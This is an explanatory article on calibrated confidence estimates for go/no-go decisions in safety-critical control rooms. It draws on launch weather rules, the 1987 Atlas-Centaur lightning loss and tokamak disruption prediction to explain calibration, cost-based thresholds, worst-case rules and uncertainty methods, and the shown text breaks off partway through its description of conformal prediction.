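# Calibrated uncertainty estimates for go or no-go decisions in safety-critical control rooms

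## What a go or no-go call is and what a confidence estimate adds

A go or no-go call is an authorised person's decision, at a set moment, on whether an operation proceeds. Launch directors make these calls before fuelling a rocket, satellite operators before moving a spacecraft, and staff at reactors and plasma experiments before starting a run. Instruments supply much of the evidence, but the decision also depends on future conditions, which control rooms increasingly use models to predict. A confidence estimate is the probability, interval or set of possible outcomes that a model attaches to a particular prediction, such as a 30% chance of lightning this afternoon instead of just "no lightning". The person still makes the call, but can use the estimate to judge how much to rely on the prediction.

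### The weather call at Cape Canaveral

Rocket launches from Cape Canaveral in Florida make a good first case, because the weather is often bad and the procedure is public. The 45th Weather Squadron, a unit of the US Space Force, issues forecasts about five days before a planned launch, according to FOX Weather's *Forecasting for a rocket launch begins months before liftoff*. Each forecast includes a "probability of violation", which *Launch Forecast FAQs*, from the squadron's parent unit, Space Launch Delta 45, defines as the probability that the weather will break a rule during the launch window. The rules consist of ten on lightning, which apply to every rocket, and others that each launch company sets for its own vehicle, usually on surface wind, temperature and rain.

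The probability of violation typically excludes wind shear at high altitude, solar activity and conditions where a booster or capsule comes down, any of which can stop a launch. A 10% probability of violation therefore does not mean a 90% chance of launching. It also does not mean a 10% chance of losing the rocket, because the predicted event is a broken rule, not an accident.

Launch weather officers estimate the probability of violation by combining observations, weather models, local knowledge and their own experience. In National Space Society's *45th Weather Squadron Control Room*, one officer explains to visitors that they use historical climate data as a baseline and compare it with the conditions they expect at launch time. The probability is therefore a forecaster's judgement that draws on models, whereas a confidence estimate in the strict sense comes directly from a model, but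 the person who receives the estimate faces the same problem in both cases.

The squadron reports go or no-go on the weather, and others decide whether to launch. This division reconciles two accounts of who decides. Meteorological Technology International's *monitoring meteorological conditions for on rocket launches* (2020) gives the squadron the official weather decision, while Washington Examiner's *The space weather experts who give the go-ahead on when to launch* gives the customer the last word. A company can choose not to launch when the weather is go, but NASA's standard for the lightning rules (2023) bars it from launching unless the weather satisfies all of them. Kathy Winters, a launch weather officer interviewed by Kimmons in *Go for launch*, had not seen a weather rule waived since she started in 2000.

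The lead weather officer sits down at the console about six hours before launch, Melody Lovin of the squadron told Meteorological Technology International. From three hours before, the whole team watches the sky and can call no-go in real time, naming the rule violated and when it expects the weather to clear. The final call comes about a minute before launch, but the team can still stop the countdown until roughly five seconds before. On 27 May 2020 the team stopped the countdown for the first crewed flight of SpaceX's Crew Dragon, which launched three days later.

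By that last minute, the officers don't need a probability because they have measurements that show whether the weather meets the rules. The probability is useful earlier, when people must commit money and effort before the measurements exist. Launch companies use it to decide whether to delay or start loading propellant. Fuelling has its own limits, including a maximum sustained wind of 37 knots, according to Central Florida Public Media's *How the US Space Force forecasts weather for rocket launches* (2026). A high probability of breaking the rules doesn't by itself mean the launch should be delayed. After thunderstorms scrubbed one Atlas launch, Spaceflight Now reported a 60% chance of violation for the following day, and the launch director told his crew they would try again. Whether that was sensible depends on the consequences of a wasted attempt and of a lost day.

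### Hard limits and the rocket lost in 1987

Unlike the forecast, the lightning rules are hard limits that forbid a go call under certain measured conditions, whatever a model predicts. For example, the operator waits 30 minutes after lightning within 10 nautical miles of the flight path, and 15 minutes after a ground sensor within 5 nautical miles of the path reads 1,500 volts per metre or more. Both rules have narrow exceptions, which also depend on measurements.

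Most of these rules guard against lightning that the rocket itself triggers. A rocket and its long, conductive exhaust plume concentrate the electric field already in the air. Roeder and McNamara, in *A Survey Of The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria*, put the increase near the rocket at more than a hundredfold. A rocket flying through a cloud can therefore trigger lightning even if the cloud is too weakly charged to produce it on its own. Apollo 12 was struck twice this way in 1969 and completed its mission.

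On 26 March 1987, NASA launched an Atlas-Centaur rocket, flight AC-67, carrying a Navy communications satellite. (The Washington Examiner gives the flight number as AC-26, but NASA's *Lightning Strike Mishap 1987* and its lightning standard both give 67.) The rocket flew through heavy rain and thick cloud, and about 48 seconds after launch it triggered a lightning flash to the ground. *The Atlas/Centaur lightning strike incident* (Christian, Mazur and colleagues, 1989) describes how the current sent a stray signal into the wiring of the flight computer. The computer swung the engines hard to one side, and the rocket tumbled and broke up.

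Two minutes before launch, a sensor near the pad measured an electric field of minus 8,207 volts per metre, and at launch it measured minus 7,360, UPI (1987) reported. A reading of minus 1,000 would have stopped a space shuttle launch. But launch teams used these readings only for crewed shuttle flights, a NASA spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Rocket May Have Sustained 9 Lightning Strikes*. He told UPI that the only electrical constraint for the Atlas-Centaur was that nobody had seen lightning within five miles of the pad, and that condition was met.

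Accounts differ on whether the team kept to its rules. The head of the investigation board thought it had, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Four Lightning Bolts Linked to Electrical Failure on Rocket*. The nearest strike he cited was 17.8 miles away, 16 minutes before launch. However, he spoke before his full board had met. The Space Review's *Weather and launch failures*, a later retrospective, lists another rule against flying through cloud more than 5,000 feet thick that reached freezing level, and concludes that the team ignored its restrictions. Both could be true if the launch met the lightning rule but broke the cloud rule.

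According to the same article, the weather had grounded the reconnaissance aircraft and driven off the observation helicopters, and only some reports showed a clear flight path. The meteorologist finally said, "Okay, I'm go if you are". The launch team took this as a go, but in The Space Review's view it really meant "I don't know".

Under the present standard, a launch operator needs "clear and convincing evidence" that the weather breaks none of the criteria, so "I don't know" now counts as no-go. The 1987 field reading, taken under thick cloud, was nearly five times the present 1,500-volt limit and would also have stopped the launch outright. NASA states that no other rocket has triggered or intercepted lightning on launch in the United States since that loss and the strict use of the rules.

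Such a record shows that the limits are strict enough, but not how many safe days they waste. Roeder and McNamara cite figures from the mid-1990s showing that the lightning rules scrubbed nearly 5% of launches from the Cape and delayed 35%. When a limit looks too strict, the remedy is to study it outside the countdown. In the summer of 1996, a harmless rise in the surface electric field just after sunrise threatened to stop a shuttle launch. NASA flew balloon-borne sensors later that season, found that the effect was too shallow to trigger lightning, and relaxed the limit for that situation.

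### What the numbers mean

Hard limits apply to quantities that people can measure now. For everything else, the operator relies on a prediction, and a few terms describe how good that prediction is.

A confidence estimate is the probability that a particular prediction is correct, while a model's overall reliability is the share of its past predictions that were correct. Suppose a model forecast the weather correctly on 95 of the last 100 days. If 90 of the 100 were quiet winter days and it was right on all of them, it was right on only five of the ten stormy summer days. On a stormy summer day, 95% would overstate the chance that its forecast is right, so the operator needs an estimate specific to that day.

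*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In symbols,

P(event | stated p) = p

which reads: among all the occasions on which the forecaster stated the probability p, the event happened in a fraction p of them. If a calibrated forecaster says 20% on fifty different days, rain falls on about ten of them. Calibration belongs to a long run of forecasts. One dry day neither confirms nor refutes a forecast of 20%, and one wet day doesn't either.

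*Discrimination* is how well a forecaster or model separates cases where the event happens from cases where it does not. A forecaster who gives high probabilities of a storm before most storms and low ones before most clear days discriminates well, even if those probabilities don't match how often storms follow.

Calibrated forecasts are of little use for deciding whether to launch on a given day if they don't discriminate between good and bad days. Suppose the weather breaks a launch rule on 30 of 100 possible launch days. Forecaster A knows only this average and gives a 30% chance of a violation every morning, while forecaster B looks at the sky and gives either 10% or 60%.

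| Forecaster and stated probability | Days | Days with a violation | Days without |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| B: 10% | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| B: 60% | 40 | 24 | 16 |

Both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose the launch team sets its threshold, the probability of the bad event above which the call is no-go, at 50%. With A's forecasts, the team tries to launch on all 100 days and wastes 30 attempts. With B's, it tries on 60 days and wastes six. If the team lowers the threshold to 20%, it never launches with A's forecasts, while its decisions with B's stay the same. A's forecast is the same every day, so the team can't use it to pick the days when the bad event is less likely. B's forecasts let the team do this, although it also stands down on 16 days when it could have launched.

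A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen violation day had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen clear day, with ties counting as half. A scores 0.5, no better than chance, and B scores about 0.79. The weather squadron starts with a climate baseline, which is exactly A's kind of forecast, and its officers then add B's kind.

*Overconfidence* means stated probabilities more extreme, or intervals narrower, than the outcomes justify. Suppose B sorts the days as before but says 1% and 95% where she used to say 10% and 60%. Her discrimination doesn't change, because the order of the days is the same, but violations now occur on one in ten of the days she rates at 1%. A team with a threshold of 5% would have stood down on those days if she had kept to 10%, and now it goes ahead. In launch weather, a hard limit would catch the error at the pad, and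 the team would waste a countdown. The error would go uncaught in a setting where nothing is measured between the prediction and the harm.

The last distinction is between uncertainty from chance (aleatoric) and uncertainty from lack of knowledge (epistemic). Even with the best instruments, nobody can say whether a growing shower will drift across the pad during a particular ten minutes, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. If the aircraft that should have measured the cloud is stuck on the ground, the resulting uncertainty is epistemic. Both kinds can produce the same 50% estimate, but they call for different responses because more data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

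The Space Review describes an Atlas launch attempt in the mid-1980s at Vandenberg, the launch base in California. A balloon sent up three hours before the planned launch had measured acceptable winds, but the meteorologist expected them to change and recommended one more, optional balloon. The test director agreed, over loud protests that the team already had enough data. The extra balloon's results came back 15 minutes before the launch time and showed winds 18% above the rocket's limit.

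### Predictive AI in control rooms in late 2026

The nuclear industry has begun to use AI, but its role in control rooms is still limited. In early October 2026, IEEE Spectrum reported that nearly all of the 94 operating US reactors had gained the option of using AI during the year and that most had taken it up, according to iXBT's *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026) and IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*. They use it mostly for paperwork. Plants must prove compliance and document how they responded to every defect, and AI helps staff search old records and draft new ones.

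The most widely available product is NIVA, a virtual assistant that Atomic Canyon (2026) opened to the North American fleet in August. It answers questions in plain language with citations to source records, and it finds past incidents similar to a current one. A troubleshooting function was still in development at launch. A user can check a citation immediately by opening the cited record, but needs many cases to check the probability stated in a confidence estimate.

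Some products come closer to operations. Nuclearn (2026) sells a system that combines sensor data with maintenance records to diagnose equipment alarms in real time, and says that several nuclear plants already use it. The company promises diagnosis "with more confidence" but publishes no accuracy figure. Blue Wave AI Labs worked with the plant operators Constellation and Southern Nuclear to develop a tool that forecasts thermal limits (caps on how hard the fuel may run) in boiling water reactors. The tool won an international award, according to Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* (2025). Regulators are still preparing for this kind of tool. An OECD project on AI for real-time plant monitoring worked through a mock safety case, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

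None of these accounts describes AI operating the reactor controls. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, expects people to keep making the operating decisions for a very long time because of risk and regulation. This view suits his business, which sells an assistant for operators rather than a replacement, but the products on offer support it.

### Calls with time for thought, and events without it

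An estimate can inform a person's call only if they have time to take it in. A launch team has days to study the weather forecast but only minutes to study the data from the last weather balloon. Satellite operators deciding whether to manoeuvre to avoid a collision may also have days.

Other events leave no such time. When lightning struck AC-67, the stray signal reached the flight computer before anyone on the ground could have noticed the flash. UPI reported that all data from the rocket stopped four seconds after the first sign of trouble. In The Space Review's slower account, the range safety officer sent the destruct command about 22 seconds after the strike, and the rocket apparently never received it. On either timing, the only human decision that could have saved the flight had to be made before liftoff.

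Plasma experiments have the same limit on a shorter timescale. In a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field, the plasma can collapse within milliseconds, so only an automatic system can respond. People decide beforehand whether to run the experiment and what predicted probability of collapse should trigger the automatic protection.

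## Defining the predicted event and setting the threshold

Tokamak operators have to decide which event a predicted probability of collapse refers to before they can choose how high it should be to trigger the machine's automatic protection. The same two steps apply to any go or no-go decision based on a prediction.

### Which event, and how soon

In a disruption, the plasma abruptly loses its confinement and deposits its energy in the surrounding vessel, which can damage components beyond repair. One response is emergency mitigation, which injects a large amount of gas or shattered pellets. This ends the run but greatly reduces the damage. On ITER, the large international tokamak under construction, mitigation will need about 30 milliseconds of warning, according to *Predicting disruptive instabilities in controlled fusion plasmas through deep learning* by Kates-Harbeck, Svyatkovskiy and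 Tang. The other response is to ramp down the plasma current slowly, which may avoid the disruption altogether but needs much more warning.

Many disruption models classify the plasma as "pre-disruptive" or not. To train one, developers pick a cut-off, say 100 milliseconds, and label every moment closer than that to a disruption as pre-disruptive. They usually pick the cut-off that best separates stable from unstable plasma, without considering how long a response takes. No single cut-off suits every cause, because some warning signs appear only tens of milliseconds before a disruption, while others, such as a build-up of impurities, develop over hundreds.

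Suppose a ramp-down takes one second. One plasma has a 2% chance of disrupting within the next second but a 60% chance within the next three. Another has a 60% chance of disrupting within the next 50 milliseconds. A model that estimates only whether a plasma is heading for a disruption could give 60% for both, although there is time for a ramp-down in the first case and only for mitigation in the second. Designers of the protection therefore need a separate probability for each response, covering the time that response takes.

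*Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (Koshizuka and Yaguchi, 2026) compared several ways of defining the event. One model learned to predict only whether a run would end in a disruption. Others used survival analysis, which estimates the distribution of the time left until an event and so gives the risk within any period. The rest learned to predict whether a disruption would happen within a fixed horizon, such as the next 120 milliseconds. *An application of survival analysis to disruption prediction via Random Forests* (2019) had already added survival analysis to an existing predictor for Alcator C-Mod, a tokamak in the US.

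A survival model has to fit the whole range of times, including moments long before a disruption when the plasma shows few signs of trouble, although the alarm depends only on the near future. A fixed horizon avoids this, but the label then jumps from 0 to 1 at 120 milliseconds before the disruption, even though nothing in the plasma changes abruptly at that point. Koshizuka and Yaguchi therefore also tried a smoothed label, borrowed from hospital early-warning systems, which rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the disruption approaches.

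The models were trained and tested separately on archived runs from three tokamaks, and had to give 40 milliseconds of warning. A ranking score (the area under the precision-recall curve) measures how well a model ranked runs that disrupted above those that did not, using only data available by that deadline. A perfect model scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of runs that disrupted. An alarm score (F1) uses a fixed threshold and combines the share of disruptions caught in time with the share of alarms that were useful.

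| Tokamak | Runs in the database | Ended in disruption | Best model | Ranking score | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIII-D | 8,608 | 14.5% | Smoothed horizon | 0.819 | 0.384 |
| Alcator C-Mod | 4,510 | 21.6% | Random forest with a fixed horizon | 0.722 | 0.308 |
| EAST | 14,347 | 31.4% | Smoothed horizon | 0.975 | 0.781 |

On all three machines, the best horizon model beat both full survival models on both scores. Smoothing the label raised the alarm score on every machine, by 0.07 to 0.34. Limiting a survival model to the horizon helped little.

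The model that learned from whole runs often raised its successful alarms more than a second before the disruption on DIII-D and EAST. But its estimates also rose early in runs that never disrupted, which caused false alarms. This model also differed from the others in its design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label. The time each response needs is a stronger argument against a "pre-disruptive" label than this result.

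When Koshizuka and Yaguchi required 300 milliseconds of warning instead of 40, the smoothed models' ranking scores fell to 0.50 or below on every machine. The scores held up better when the training horizon was at least as long as the required warning. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues had similarly found that a model tuned for 30 milliseconds of warning and one tuned for 1,000 each did better at its own range. A model that works well for triggering mitigation may therefore work poorly for deciding when to start a ramp-down.

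Even at 40 milliseconds, the alarm scores on two of the three machines were low, and they depended heavily on chance. Three versions of the smoothed model for DIII-D that differed only in their random training seed had alarm scores of 0.098, 0.441 and 0.613. Their ranking scores varied much less, from 0.773 to 0.865. Part of the difference came from where the threshold fell, since Koshizuka and Yaguchi had to set it for each version using a sample of fewer than 1,200 runs.

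They chose thresholds that would raise an alarm in about 1% of the runs without a disruption. This limits false alarms but doesn't weigh them against missed disruptions. As Kates-Harbeck and colleagues point out, a false alarm wastes experimental time, whereas a missed disruption does its full damage. A lower threshold misses fewer disruptions but raises more false alarms, so the right level depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

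### A threshold from costs

The arithmetic is easier to follow for launch weather, where the probability of violation already refers to a defined event in a defined period. Suppose standing down for the day costs 1 unit. Fuelling the rocket and then scrubbing because the weather breaks a rule costs 4, and launching costs 0. If p is the probability of a violation, going ahead costs 4p on average, while standing down costs 1 whatever the weather does. Going ahead is cheaper when

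4p < 1, or p < 0.25.

The threshold is therefore 25%. It depends only on the ratio between the costs, so the team needn't agree on what a unit is worth in dollars.

More generally, let F be the extra cost of standing down on a day when the launch would have succeeded, and M the extra cost of going ahead on a day when it would not. The threshold is then F / (F + M). In this example F is 1, and M is 3 because standing down on a bad day would still have cost 1.

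The same reasoning applies to the Atlas launch director who planned another attempt despite a 60% chance of violation. At the costs above, his attempt would have cost 2.4 on average, compared with 1 for standing down. But a scrub may have cost him little more than the lost day. If fuelling and draining the rocket added less than two-thirds of the cost of a lost day, trying again was the better choice.

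All of this assumes that p is right. Suppose the model predicts a 15% chance that the weather will break a rule, but on such days it actually does so 35% of the time. The team goes ahead expecting an average loss of 0.6, but the actual average is 4 × 0.35 = 1.4, compared with 1 for standing down. Over a hundred such days, the team loses 40 units more by trusting the model than it would by standing down.

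An error that doesn't cross the threshold leaves the decision unchanged. If the true rate were 22%, each go would have an expected loss of 0.88 instead of the predicted 0.6, which is still less than the loss of 1 from standing down. Errors that make the team too cautious also increase the loss. If the model gives 35% when the true rate is 15%, the team stands down at a loss of 1, when going ahead would have had an expected loss of 0.6.

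The threshold also applies only to a probability. The smoothed disruption models produce a score that lies, at best, somewhere between the probability of a disruption within the shorter time and the probability within the longer one. Before comparing such a score with a threshold derived from costs, one would have to find out how often disruptions follow each score.

### The value of waiting

Often the team can also wait for better information. Suppose p is 0.30. Going ahead would cost 1.2 on average, so of the two immediate options the team should stand down, at a cost of 1. But it could instead pay 0.1 to hold the countdown for an updated forecast. There is a 0.6 chance that the update will put the probability at 0.05, in which case the team goes ahead at an average cost of 0.2. There is a 0.4 chance that the update will put it at 0.675, in which case the team stands down at a cost of 1.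 The expected cost of waiting is

0.1 + (0.6 × 0.2) + (0.4 × 1) = 0.62.

Waiting therefore saves 0.38 compared with standing down immediately. The update would be worth buying at any price below 0.48.

The two possible updates average 0.30 (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.675), the same as the present estimate. This must be true of calibrated forecasts, because if the updates tended to be higher than the present estimate, that estimate would be too low.

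An update is worth getting only if it could change the decision. If the updated estimate could only be 0.26 or 0.34, the team would stand down either way, and the 0.1 spent on the update would be wasted. The optional balloon at Vandenberg was worth releasing because the meteorologist expected the winds to change, so a new reading could turn a go into a no-go.

Even a perfect forecast isn't always worth waiting for. With one, the team would launch on every good day and stand down on every bad one, for an average loss of p. Compared with the best decision the team could make without it, this reduces the loss by 3p if p is below 0.25, and by 1 − p if p is above. If obtaining the forecast adds a loss of 0.1, waiting for it can't reduce the total loss when p is below about 3% or above 90%. An overconfident model pushes estimates towards these extremes, so a team that trusts it will skip checks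 that could have revealed the error.

Waiting can also remove options. Predictions tend to improve as a disruption approaches, but the time for a ramp-down runs out first, followed by the time for mitigation. Designers of the protection system have to weigh the loss of the ramp-down against the benefit of a more certain prediction.

### When the loss is catastrophic

Suppose that going ahead risks destroying the vehicle, rather than just a scrubbed launch, and that this would be a loss of 10,000 units, while standing down is still a loss of 1. The threshold falls to 1 in 10,000, so very small errors in the predicted probability matter. If the model gives 1 in 20,000 when the true probability is 1 in 2,000, the team expects an average loss of 0.5 units per go decision, but the actual average is 5. Checking such small probabilities against outcomes would take far more cases than most control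 rooms will ever have.

People may also disagree about how to value the loss. A rocket has a price, but there is no agreed value for the life of a crew member or for the years that a programme might lose after an accident. If one group puts the loss at 10,000 and another puts it at 1,000,000, their thresholds differ by a factor of a hundred, and better forecasts won't settle the disagreement. With a hard limit, like those for lightning, the team doesn't have to make this calculation during the countdown, but the people who wrote the limit still had to weigh launch delays against the risk of losing a rocket.

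### Worst-case rules

One alternative is to plan for the worst plausible outcome instead of the average. This approach starts from a prediction set, a list of outcomes that a method builds from past cases to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, work out how a cautious person should act on such a set. For each action, the person finds the worst outcome in the set, and then picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In symbols, if c(a, y) is the cost of action a when the outcome is y, and C is the prediction set, the rule is to choose the action a that minimises

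max c(a, y) over all y in C.

In the launch example, if the set contains only "the weather meets the rules", the worst possible loss from going ahead is 0, so the team goes. If the set also contains "the weather breaks a rule", the worst possible loss is 4 for going ahead and 1 for standing down, so the team stands down.

The true outcome lies in the set at least 95% of the time, so the rule guarantees that the loss will be no higher than the worst one in the set at least that often. Kiyani and colleagues prove that no other rule offers a better guarantee of this kind to someone who knows only the set and its coverage. The rule is therefore best for someone who wants to limit the loss they will exceed in no more than 5% of cases, which is called value at risk in finance. Someone who wants the lowest average loss needs probabilities. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025)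 points out that a prediction set provides no quantitative assessment of risk. For example, "the weather breaks a rule" might be in the set with a probability of 6% or 60%.

Kiyani and colleagues tested their method on chest X-rays. A model estimated whether each patient was healthy or had COVID-19, pneumonia or a lung opacity, and each method then chose between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and more tests. Each combination of condition and action had a score from 0 to 10. Choosing the action with the best expected score, using calibrated probabilities, gave the highest average result but meant taking no action for more than 60% of patients with COVID-19. The worst-case method, with sets built to miss 2% of cases, cut this to below 10% and lowered the average score by less than 5%.

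Much of this difference reflects the scores in the table. A patient with COVID-19 scores 0 with no action and 8 with more tests, while a healthy patient scores 10 with no action and 4 with more tests. Missing an infection therefore loses 8 points, and testing a healthy person loses 6. If these were the only diagnoses and actions, the threshold rule above would favor no action until the probability of COVID-19 reached 6 / (6 + 8), or 43%, which few doctors would accept. The expected-score method applied the table correctly, but the table's penalty for a missed infection was too small.

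In *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, Wang and Dobriban (2026) reran the experiment with the losses from severe mistakes multiplied by ten. With their figures, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 6%. They found that the worst-case method did badly with these larger losses when they let the prediction sets miss more cases.

The worst-case method has this weakness because it ignores whatever lies outside the set. Even if a 95% set has its stated coverage on each individual day, which real methods generally can't guarantee, it can omit any outcome with a probability of 5% or less. The team's threshold is therefore effectively 5%, whatever a bad outcome costs. This is stricter than the 25% derived above for a scrub that costs 4, but 500 times too high for losing the vehicle, which costs 10,000. If the chance of losing the vehicle is 4%, the set can omit that outcome,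 and the team then goes ahead at an average cost of 400.

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, points out that value at risk limits how often failures happen but ignores how bad they are. He describes an alternative, conditional value at risk, which averages the losses in the worst cases. With a 4% chance of losing 10,000 and otherwise nothing, value at risk at the 5% level is 0, because a loss occurs less than 5% of the time. Conditional value at risk is 8,000, the average loss over the worst 5% of cases.

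Wang and Dobriban keep the prediction set and add a penalty for what it leaves out. Let α be the share of cases that the set may miss. If the worst cost outside the set is higher than the worst cost inside it, the highest average cost that an action could have is

worst cost inside + α × (worst cost outside − worst cost inside).

The team picks the action for which this figure is lowest. Suppose a 95% set contains only good weather, and standing down has a loss of 1. If a violation has a loss of 4, the figure for going ahead is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, so the team goes. If a violation has a loss of 10,000, the figure is 500, and the team stands down. With a set that may miss 5% of cases, going ahead is acceptable only if the loss from a violation is below 20. For a loss of 10,000, the set would have to miss fewer than 1 case in 10,000. This is the same cost-based threshold, with α (the share of cases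 the set may miss) in place of p, so the team still has to agree on the loss from a catastrophe.

In Wang and Dobriban's higher-stakes X-ray test, their rule almost eliminated the worst mistakes while keeping the average loss close to that of the expected-cost method. With the original scores, it made fewer of these mistakes than Kiyani and colleagues' method but had a slightly higher average loss. Wang and Dobriban's other test was a simplified driving task, so neither rule has yet been tested under control-room conditions.

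Coverage is an average over all cases, so it may hide failures on the days when the team decides to go ahead. Suppose a team receives one prediction set a day for 100 days, 95 of the sets contain the true outcome, and the team goes ahead on 20 of the days. If all five misses fall on those 20 days, a quarter of the go calls relied on a set that was wrong. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* addresses this with a separate guarantee for each action, including one for the go calls alone.

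*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) applies the worst-case rule to a separate prediction set for each action. A plasma's chance of disrupting may depend on whether a ramp-down has begun, so its operators need a prediction for each choice. A launch team doesn't need separate predictions for the weather, which will be the same whether or not the rocket flies.

### What calibrated probabilities are useful for

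The cost-based threshold assumes calibrated probabilities, but ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* argues that calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions, because a calibrated forecast may not discriminate. Forecasters A and B from the previous section were both calibrated, but only B could tell good launch days from bad ones.

Under the costs above, a team with a threshold of 25% that uses A's constant 30% forecast never launches, and loses 100 units over the 100 days. If it uses B's forecasts, it launches on the 60 days rated at 10%. It loses 4 units for each of the six violations on those days and 1 for each of the 40 days it stands down, for a total of 64.

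In defence of calibration, Simeone and Kiyani et al. both argue that acting on a calibrated forecast as if it were true gives the best average result of any rule that uses only that forecast. Consider all the days when the forecaster stated the same probability p. Going ahead on those days gives an average loss of 4p, and standing down gives a loss of 1. A team that knows only the forecast can't tell these days apart, so its best option is to choose the action with the smaller average loss for all of them.

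This is true, but the guarantee is weaker than it seems because it covers only how well the team uses the forecast it has. With A's forecasts, the team's lowest possible loss is 100, since launching every day would bring a loss of 120. Simeone accepts this limit and notes that a calibrated forecast can be completely uninformative.

Calibration does let the team know in advance what its calls will cost. With B's original forecasts, it can calculate the total cost of 64 before the first launch. With B's overconfident forecasts of 1% and 95%, the team makes the same calls at a threshold of 25%, but it expects a total cost of about 42 when the actual cost is still 64. A manager who used the estimate of 42 to decide whether the launch campaign was affordable could decide wrongly, even though every daily call was right.

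ICLR Blogposts adds that a team with a good record of past outcomes can manage without calibration by testing different thresholds on those cases and keeping the one that would have cost least. This is realistic for launch weather, where forecasters see many violations, but much harder for accidents, where there may be no past cases to test. The team would also have to repeat the tests whenever the costs changed. If a scrub came to cost 10 units instead of 4, a team with calibrated probabilities would only have to lower its threshold from 25% to 10%.

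## Producing a confidence estimate for each prediction

A threshold based on the consequences of errors applies to a probability, but many models don't supply a reliable one. A classifier typically computes a raw score for each outcome and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100, but this conversion doesn't ensure that the percentages match how often the outcomes happen. Training rewards high scores for the right answers in past cases, and a flexible model can fit those cases so closely that its percentages are too extreme on new ones. A model that predicts a quantity often gives a single value without a range.

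Suppose a model predicts a maximum sustained wind of 30 knots at the launch pad tomorrow, and the limit for fuelling is 37. The launch team needs to know how likely the wind is to exceed 37 knots, which they can't work out from the single figure of 30. Developers can build a model that estimates its own uncertainty, or they can take a finished model and correct its output using past cases. Many systems do both.

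### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. In a deep ensemble, the usual version for neural networks, each network predicts a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value. The networks start training from different random settings, so their predictions differ slightly, and the ensemble averages the predicted distributions.

Suppose five networks predict 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34 knots, each with a standard deviation of 3. The variance of the combined prediction is the average of the networks' own variances plus the variance of their means:

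3² + 8 = 17,

which gives a standard deviation of 4.1 knots. The 9 is the networks' estimate of the randomness in the wind itself (aleatoric uncertainty). The 8 comes from their disagreement (epistemic uncertainty), and more training data could reduce it. If each network's distribution is bell-shaped, the middle network alone puts the chance of exceeding 37 knots at 1%. The ensemble puts it at about 4%, mainly because of the network that predicts 34.

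Five networks take five times as much computing to train and run as one, although they can run in parallel. The method relies on the networks making different errors, but networks trained on the same records often make the same ones. If the records contain no squall line, all five may predict 30 knots when one arrives, and their agreement will wrongly indicate high confidence. Varying the type of model and its inputs reduces this risk.

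Averaging can also make an ensemble underconfident. Suppose an event happens half the time, and two calibrated models with independent evidence each give it a probability of 80%. Each model's evidence multiplies the odds by four, so together they justify odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%, but the average is still 80%.

### Bayesian neural networks and Monte Carlo dropout

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), whereas an ordinary network has a single value for each. Developers choose a starting distribution, called the prior, and training updates it with the data. To make a prediction, the software draws a set of weights at random, runs the network, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results reflects how uncertain the weights are.

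Exact updating is impractical for a network of useful size, so developers usually search among simple distributions for the one closest to the exact answer. Giving each weight a mean and a spread doubles the number of values to train, and each prediction takes many runs of the network. The simple distributions usually ignore how the weights depend on each other, which tends to make the spread too narrow. A poorly chosen prior can also distort the result.

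Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that takes less computation. Dropout switches off random neurons during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Normally every neuron is on when the network makes predictions. Monte Carlo dropout keeps the random switching, runs the network perhaps 100 times on the same input, and treats the spread of the results as the uncertainty. It needs only one network, trained with dropout. But the spread depends on the share of neurons the developers choose to switch off, and it doesn't necessarily shrink with more training data.

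### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs lead to similar outputs. Developers choose a kernel, a function that sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. The method produces a mean and a variance for every new input. The variance is small near past cases and grows further away from them.

Gaussian process regression suits problems with a few hundred past cases. The standard method's computing time grows with the cube of the number of training cases, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. The estimate also depends heavily on the kernel, the function that sets how strongly the model relates one case to another. Once the developers have fixed the kernel's settings, the variance depends on where the past cases lie, not on how wrong the predictions were there. The standard version assumes the same amount of noise everywhere, so it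 can give the same range for a squally afternoon as for a calm morning.

### Quantile regression

Quantile regression trains a model to predict a value that the outcome will stay below at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. It does this by penalizing errors unevenly. For a wind forecast at the 95% level, the penalty is 0.95 for each knot the wind is above the prediction and 0.05 for each knot it is below. Raising the prediction slightly reduces the penalty by 0.95 per knot on days when the wind is above it and adds 0.05 per knot on days when the wind is below it. These changes balance, and the total penalty is lowest, when the wind is above the prediction on 5% of days, because 0.95 × 5% equals 0.05 × 95%.

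A second model, trained for the 5% level, supplies the lower end of a 90% interval. If the upper end, the 95% value, is 36 knots for tomorrow, the predicted chance of breaking the 37-knot limit is below 5%. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and needs only an extra model, or an extra output, for each level. However, few past cases lie near the extremes, so a 99.9% level may be estimated from only a handful of days. Separately trained levels can even cross, with the 95% value below the 90% one. The intervals are also not guaranteed to achieve their stated coverage on new data.

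### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction provides such a guarantee, and works with any model because it uses only the model's errors on past cases. The split version has five steps:

1. Set aside cases that play no part in training, say 99 days.
2. Run the finished model on each of them and record the size of its error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply the target coverage by the number of held-out cases plus one, rounding up if necessary. For a 90% target, this is 0.90 × 100 = 90.
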